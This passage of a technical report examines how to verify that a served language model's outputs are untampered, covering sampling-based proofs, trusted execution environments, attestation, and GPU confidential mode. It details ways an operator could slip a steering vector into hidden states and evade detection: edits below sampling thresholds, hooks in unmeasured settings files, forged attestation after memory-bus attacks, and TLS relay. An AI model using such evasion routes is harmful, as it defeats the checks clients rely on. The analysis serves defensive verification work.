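| Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 6000D | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, RTX 6000D | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first proof took about 1,000 times as long as the inference it covered, and the second about 100 times. Relative to inference, FlashProve-Next has so far been no faster than complete proofs of much larger models, although it has the advantage of covering the floating-point run. Song suggests limiting the total proving time by proving only 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. A single altered reply would then usually go undetected, as with any 1% audit.

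### What the samples miss

FlashProve-Next samples from three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the reply, and the choices of tokens. By default, each pool has a threshold of one half and gets 105 samples, for a total of 315. If at least half of a pool is wrong, the probability that all 105 samples miss the errors is at most $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that tries $2^{64}$ times has less than one chance in a trillion of getting such a proof accepted.

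FlashProve-Next guarantees nothing when the fraction of wrong work is below the threshold. Song writes that a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still be accepted. The guarantee allows this, but in practice 105 samples would almost certainly hit an error if 49% of the work were wrong. The samples are more likely to miss small edits, as the table shows for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The last column uses the 691 samples per pool that a threshold of 0.1 requires.

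| What is wrong | Share of the pool | 105 samples | 691 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the work | 1/2 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One of 80 equal layers, at every token | 1/80 | 73% | 99.98% |
| The choice of one token | 1/1,000 | 10% | 50% |
| One layer at one token | 1/80,000 | 0.13% | 0.86% |

The figures for layers assume that the samples fall evenly across them. FlashProve-Next would do somewhat better, because it also counts the sublayers just above an edit as wrong. But an attacker might be able to split $v$ across many layers so that each part stays within the rounding limits, and then no sample would fail.

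The percentages also apply only to a single attempt. If the provider derives the challenge from its own commitment, an attacker who alters one layer has a 27% chance of escaping detection on each attempt and needs about four attempts on average. FlashProve-Next's second mode prevents this by having the client or an auditor release a random seed only after recording the commitment. That mode takes 51 samples per pool, which would catch the altered layer 47% of the time.

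Song acknowledges this limit, listing "small tampering with output tokens" among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect against if the provider did the full computation. It would not protect against Worker 3's tampering either, because the worker runs all its layers correctly before adding $v$.

A client who cares about small edits can ask for a lower threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073, or 691 per pool, and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The check would then almost always catch an edit to a whole layer, but it would still miss one altered token choice half the time and an edit to one layer at one token more than 99% of the time.

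By the same formula, extending the full guarantee to one layer in 80 would take about 5,800 samples per pool. Extending it to one layer at one token would take 5.8 million, but the whole reply involves only 80,000 such steps, so proving all of them would take less work.

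## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

The checks in the previous sections look for evidence that worker 3 altered a hidden state. A trusted execution environment (TEE) aims to prevent the alteration. It is a part of a processor that the machine's owner and operating system can't read or change. If worker 3's layers run inside a TEE, the operator can't add $v$ to the hidden states or copy the keys that authenticate worker 3's messages to worker 4.

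The client checks which code the machine is running and relies on the hardware to keep that code and its data intact. The client doesn't recompute anything, so it needs no tolerance for rounding, and a tiny $v$ is as hard to insert as a large one. But it gets no direct evidence about any particular hidden state, so if the isolation fails, the client can't tell an altered answer from an unaltered one.

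### Isolation and memory encryption

Slalom paired an enclave, a small protected program, with an unprotected GPU. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. A VM protected this way is called a confidential VM. Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) both offer this.

The hypervisor, the host software that runs the VMs, can normally read and write all their memory. The processor blocks this access for a confidential VM. It also encrypts the VM's memory with a key the host never has, so someone who reads the memory chips directly sees only ciphertext.

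A host that can't read a page of memory might still replace it with an older encrypted copy. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV because SEV-SNP protects against attacks on memory integrity.

Other devices in the server can't access the VM's private memory either. The VM encrypts data for a device before passing it through a shared buffer. This should stop a compromised DPU from changing weights or hidden states by direct memory access. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs also block every path a BMC could use to reach a tenant's data.

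### From startup to the release of keys

Isolation helps the client only if the client knows that it is on and what software is inside. Measured boot provides a record of that software. Before each component starts, the one before it computes its hash and adds it to a running measurement $m$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component})).$$

Software can extend the measurement but can't overwrite it. As an example, suppose the hash were a simple rule that multiplies the old value by 10, adds the component's number, and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 0, components 3, 5 and 8 give 3, 35 and 55. If someone replaces the 5 with a 6, the final value is 65. The attacker could restore the 55 by also changing the 8 to 99, but finding such a replacement is infeasible with a real hash function.

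Secure boot prevents software without an approved signature from starting, whereas measured boot lets it start but records what it was.

The client then uses the measurement as follows:

1. It sends the confidential VM a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The VM creates a key pair and requests a report from the processor, passing along the nonce and a hash of its new public key.
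3. The processor's trusted components sign a report that contains these values, the measurement, the firmware version and the security settings.
4. The client checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, and confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked them. It looks for its own nonce, which rules out an old report, and compares the measurement with an approved value.
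5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its secrets with the VM's public key and sends them. These may be the prompt or the key that decrypts the model's weights.

A separate key service can do the last two steps for the client. The approved measurement has to come from someone the client trusts, or from public source code that anyone can build to get the same value.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes attestation as typically a single step at startup, which adds no delay to individual requests. A client that connects weeks later relies on that old check. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) recommends repeating attestation regularly.

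### Binding the model's hash to the report

A measurement of the serving software doesn't identify the weights, which are usually in a separate file. One solution is to put the expected hash of the weights into the measured software. At startup, the software hashes the weights file and stops if the two hashes differ. The measurement covers both this check and the expected hash, so an approved measurement also identifies the model.

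The VM can instead report the hash each time. TDX and SEV-SNP reports have a field for data that the VM supplies, and the VM could fill it with

$$d = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, H(\text{weights}) \,\|\, \text{public key}).$$

The client computes the hash $d$ from the published weights and compares it with the value in the attestation report. However, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) points out that SEV-SNP firmware signs the field containing this value without interpreting it. A dishonest program could load altered weights and still supply the correct hash. The client must therefore also check the measurement, which shows whether an approved program computed $d$.

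*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the running application. When the confidential VM starts, it measures a module in its operating system. A trusted service checks the reports from the VM and its GPU, then gives this module a signing key. The module hashes the application and signs the result, and the service releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches the user's policy. Extending the hash to cover the weights would bind the model in the same way.

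Hashing the weights at load time does not detect changes made in memory after the check, an attack Eclypsium demonstrated. A confidential VM is supposed to prevent this by stopping anyone outside it from writing to its memory. The GPU needs equivalent protection because it holds the weights while the model runs.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and continued it in Blackwell (including the B200). The GPU extends the confidential VM rather than replacing it. A driver inside the VM exchanges keys with the GPU's firmware, and the two then encrypt and authenticate the data they send each other. They also number their messages, as TLS does, to block replays.

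The GPU also signs its own attestation reports. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each chip, and during startup the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the signing key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) describes how a program in the VM checks these reports. The program verifies a chain of five certificates, checks with NVIDIA that none has been revoked, and compares 64 measurement records with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. The records cover the GPU's firmware and configuration, but not the model.

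According to NVIDIA's release notes, the driver blocks work on the GPU until someone sets a "ready" bit, which users can do by hand. This is less strict than the account by Nertney and Mandakolathur, who write that GPU programs can run only after successful attestation. A client should therefore make sure that the measured software in the VM checks the GPU's report before setting the bit.

The H100 protects data in the GPU's own memory with access control rather than encryption. A firewall blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from most of the control registers, small storage cells that govern how the GPU operates. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about four million register addresses from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned another value. NVIDIA hasn't fully documented what these registers do, so outsiders can't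 easily judge whether they are harmless.

The memory chips are inside the GPU's package, so reading them directly would require opening the package and probing tiny connections. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises.

Gu and colleagues also found that some control data is unprotected. The driver sends encrypted commands to the GPU through a shared buffer, but most of the surrounding bookkeeping is in plain text. An attacker on the host can't alter a command, but could reorder, repeat or skip commands by changing the pointers that determine which one comes next. The researchers say this may partly undermine the integrity of execution. They haven't shown that it can produce a chosen change to a hidden state, and steering with it looks difficult because $v$ requires precise control over thousands of numbers. They reported the findings to NVIDIA.

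Large models need several GPUs, which exchange parts of their hidden states over a fast connection called NVLink. A Hopper server with eight GPUs can assign all of them, and the four switches connecting them, to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA includes the switches in the attestation for this mode. No other tenant shares the NVLink connections, but the traffic on them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic.

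| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory of the VM | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted and authenticated |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Access control; accounts differ on encryption |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a close relative of the B200, encrypts its memory. NVIDIA's white paper mentions only NVLink encryption, and the release notes mention encrypted memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU package.

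The newer Vera Rubin generation extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Stages on separate servers still need authenticated connections between their confidential VMs.

### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They ran each test twice on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, once with confidential mode and once without. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3%, but with unmodified software the loss could reach 30 to 40%.

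*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares confidential and normal runs on a rented cloud server with one H100 and requests sent at a fixed rate. In the confidential runs, throughput was 15.0 and 17.5% lower, and the first token took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. The paper reports the throughput gaps as 17.7 and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential run. Secure Boot, one of the usual protections, was off.

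The largest losses appear when a server keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 serve three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with only one model in GPU memory at a time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

| Test | Set-up | Loss of throughput |
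|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model, tuned | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, tuned | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
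| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping three models | 31–41% |

These differences come from communication between the CPU and GPU, since the model's arithmetic runs at almost the same speed in either mode. Each command the CPU sends to start work on the GPU has to cross the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command, up from 3.45. One vLLM set-up issued about 185 commands per decoding step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5.

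Software can avoid most of this by recording the commands for a whole step and sending them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41x to 1.04x.

Normally, the GPU starts the next step while the chosen token is still being copied to the CPU. With unmodified SGLang in confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for this copy. Moving the copy to a background task cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode. In tests of a 72-billion-parameter model with the changed software, most performance losses were around 1%, though the loss was 6.5% for one combination of a long prompt and a long reply.

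With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of this overhead occurs during prefill, so the percentage performance loss is greatest for short replies. On eight B200s, the loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048.

Loading a model is slow in confidential mode because all the weights must cross the encrypted connection from the CPU. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode reduced the connection's speed from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. At those speeds, the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model would take 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. The delay hardly affects a server that loads one model and keeps it, but it recurs each time a server swaps models.

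The same bottleneck affects systems that run prefill and decoding on separate machines. Network cards usually read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the key-value cache has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown.

### Valid reports from faulty software

Attestation identifies the code that a machine loaded, but it doesn't show that the code is correct. If an approved program computes $M_3$ incorrectly, the hardware will still protect that computation. No attestation check would have caught the 2025 sampling bug in Anthropic's service, because the bug was in the software that the company meant to run.

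A hidden feature can be as harmful as a bug. PyTorch lets programs attach hooks, which are functions that receive a layer's output and may change it. Developers use hooks to study models, and a hook that adds $v$ takes a few lines of code. If worker 3 built such a hook into its serving software, the measurement would change and the client would reject the report. But if the approved software reads its hooks from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, worker 3 could put $v$ in that file without changing the report.

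The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded. If an attacker takes over a running server by sending it malicious data, as the vLLM flaw described earlier allowed, the attacker's code runs inside the protected area and the old measurement is still valid.

An attacker may not even need a bug to compromise an attested VM. Schambach and colleagues describe how the administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, can open a command line inside the VM and act with full privileges. Their system gives secrets only to the attested application and disables the functions that copy its memory. Leaving remote access out of the approved software would be simpler and would also keep the administrator from interfering with the model while it runs.

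Because of these limits, somebody has to review the software behind an approved measurement, which is easier when there is less code. A confidential VM contains an entire operating system, the serving program and the GPU driver, which is far more code than Slalom's enclave held.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, three physical attacks, WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, defeated TEEs. In each, the attacker places a small circuit called an interposer between the server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current server processors, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

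This can reveal a secret even if the attacker never breaks the encryption. Suppose a program processes a secret key one bit at a time, changing the number at some address if the bit is 1 and rewriting the same number if it is 0. An attacker who watches the ciphertext at that address can recover the key, because the ciphertext changes only when the bit is 1.

TEE.fail records ciphertexts. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same location in memory, so an attacker can access data protected at one address through the other. On Intel's systems, the key that signs attestation reports is in main memory, where an attacker can extract it.

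Such an attacker can then forge reports. Worker 3's operator could run the model on an unprotected machine, add $v$, and sign a false report that the approved software is running in a confidential VM, and the signature would be valid. A protected GPU doesn't solve the problem because, as Gu and colleagues note, whoever compromises the confidential VM also undermines the integrity of the GPU's protection.

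Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to defend against physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but lists protection against interposers on memory connections as a goal. NVIDIA depends on the CPU makers to provide that protection for the VM's memory.

A real fix would require new encryption hardware. Intel's older SGX for consumer processors resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

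The available responses try to establish who has physical control of a machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for each machine's unique identifier. AMD can issue attestation keys tied to a particular cloud company. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works like Intel's scheme but covers processors from several makers:

1. An organization reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it.
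2. A client checks the attestation report in the usual way and extracts the identifier from the report or its certificates.
3. The client accepts the machine only if the organization has signed that identifier.

The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home can't pass that machine off as one in a guarded data center, because the manufacturer's certificates tie the key to the home machine's identifier.

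This defends well against outsiders, but not against the organization itself. The client has to trust the owner of the hardware, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. In a pipeline of volunteers' machines, every operator has physical access to the hardware, so the scheme offers little protection unless the client has reason to trust the operators.

### Relaying an attested connection

A genuine report from a secure machine is useless if the client is connected to a different one. Many systems try to prevent this by including the report in the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection. The report typically contains the client's nonce and a hash of the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues showed that an attacker who obtains the matching private key can get around this:

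1. The client tries to connect to the confidential VM but reaches the attacker's machine, and sends its nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the real VM, which returns a fresh, valid report.
3. The attacker passes the report to the client and uses the stolen private key to complete the handshake.

A client's checks can all succeed even when it shares its encryption keys with an attacker's machine, which can run an altered model. Sardar and colleagues analyzed seven ways of binding an attestation report to a connection during the handshake. They used a program that searches for flaws in security protocols and found all seven insecure.

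The attacker needs a private key, which is a significant obstacle. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which reproduces the public record for one affected system, confirms that the attack depends on extracting this key. But the attacker doesn't necessarily need physical access, because software inside the VM generates the key and may generate a weak one. Some AMD processors, for example, had a flaw that made them return poor random numbers while reporting success. A safer protocol would keep one leaked key from exposing the whole connection.

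Tying the report to the connection's secret prevents the attack above. In that attack, the client shares one secret with the attacker, say 17, and the attacker shares another with the VM, say 42. If the VM includes a hash of its connection's secret in the report, the report will contain the hash of 42. The client expects the hash of 17, so it rejects the report.

Both sides know the final secret only after the handshake, so Sardar and colleagues urge developers to attest then, which also makes it easy to repeat the check during a long connection. Another approach, TLSLatch, leaves existing applications unchanged. According to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), it attests that the server's one-time key material for the current connection came from inside the protected VM, and holds back the client's data until this check succeeds.

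The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. By September 2026, the makers of affected systems had published 12 security advisories about attestation during the handshake, and one maker, Privasys, had switched to attestation after the handshake. A project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had archived its vulnerable code. Sardar and colleagues considered two systems, one from Edgeless Systems and one from Meta, still vulnerable at that point.

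Attested TLS has been rated one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. That comparison is incomplete, since the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks never received scores. The relay flaw is also much easier to fix because it requires new software rather than new processors.

Each connection between pipeline stages needs the same protection. Worker 4 must check that the hidden states it receives come from the confidential VM named in worker 3's report. Otherwise, an ordinary machine holding the connection's keys could sit between them and add $v$ to every message.

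### Systems in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to process requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log from which it can't secretly remove entries. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log, so Apple can't send one user's requests to a secret version of the software without the device noticing. Outside researchers can inspect the published software. Apple also left out remote command lines and general debugging tools, so an administrator can't use the route described above.

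In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference with large language models. Users' data stays encrypted except inside servers whose code has been verified through attestation, and the same mechanism can protect the model's weights from theft. The main aim is confidentiality, but isolation that prevents an administrator from reading hidden states generally also prevents them from being changed by that administrator.

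Meta uses TEEs in Private Processing, which provides AI features for WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Private Processing among the systems that the relay finding affects.

All of these systems depend on the chip's manufacturer being honest. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it, so a dishonest manufacturer could sign a false report for any machine. For most clients, Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is at least a separate company from the provider, but with Private Cloud Compute, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. Outsiders can check the software through the public log, but they still have to trust Apple's hardware to report accurately what it is running.
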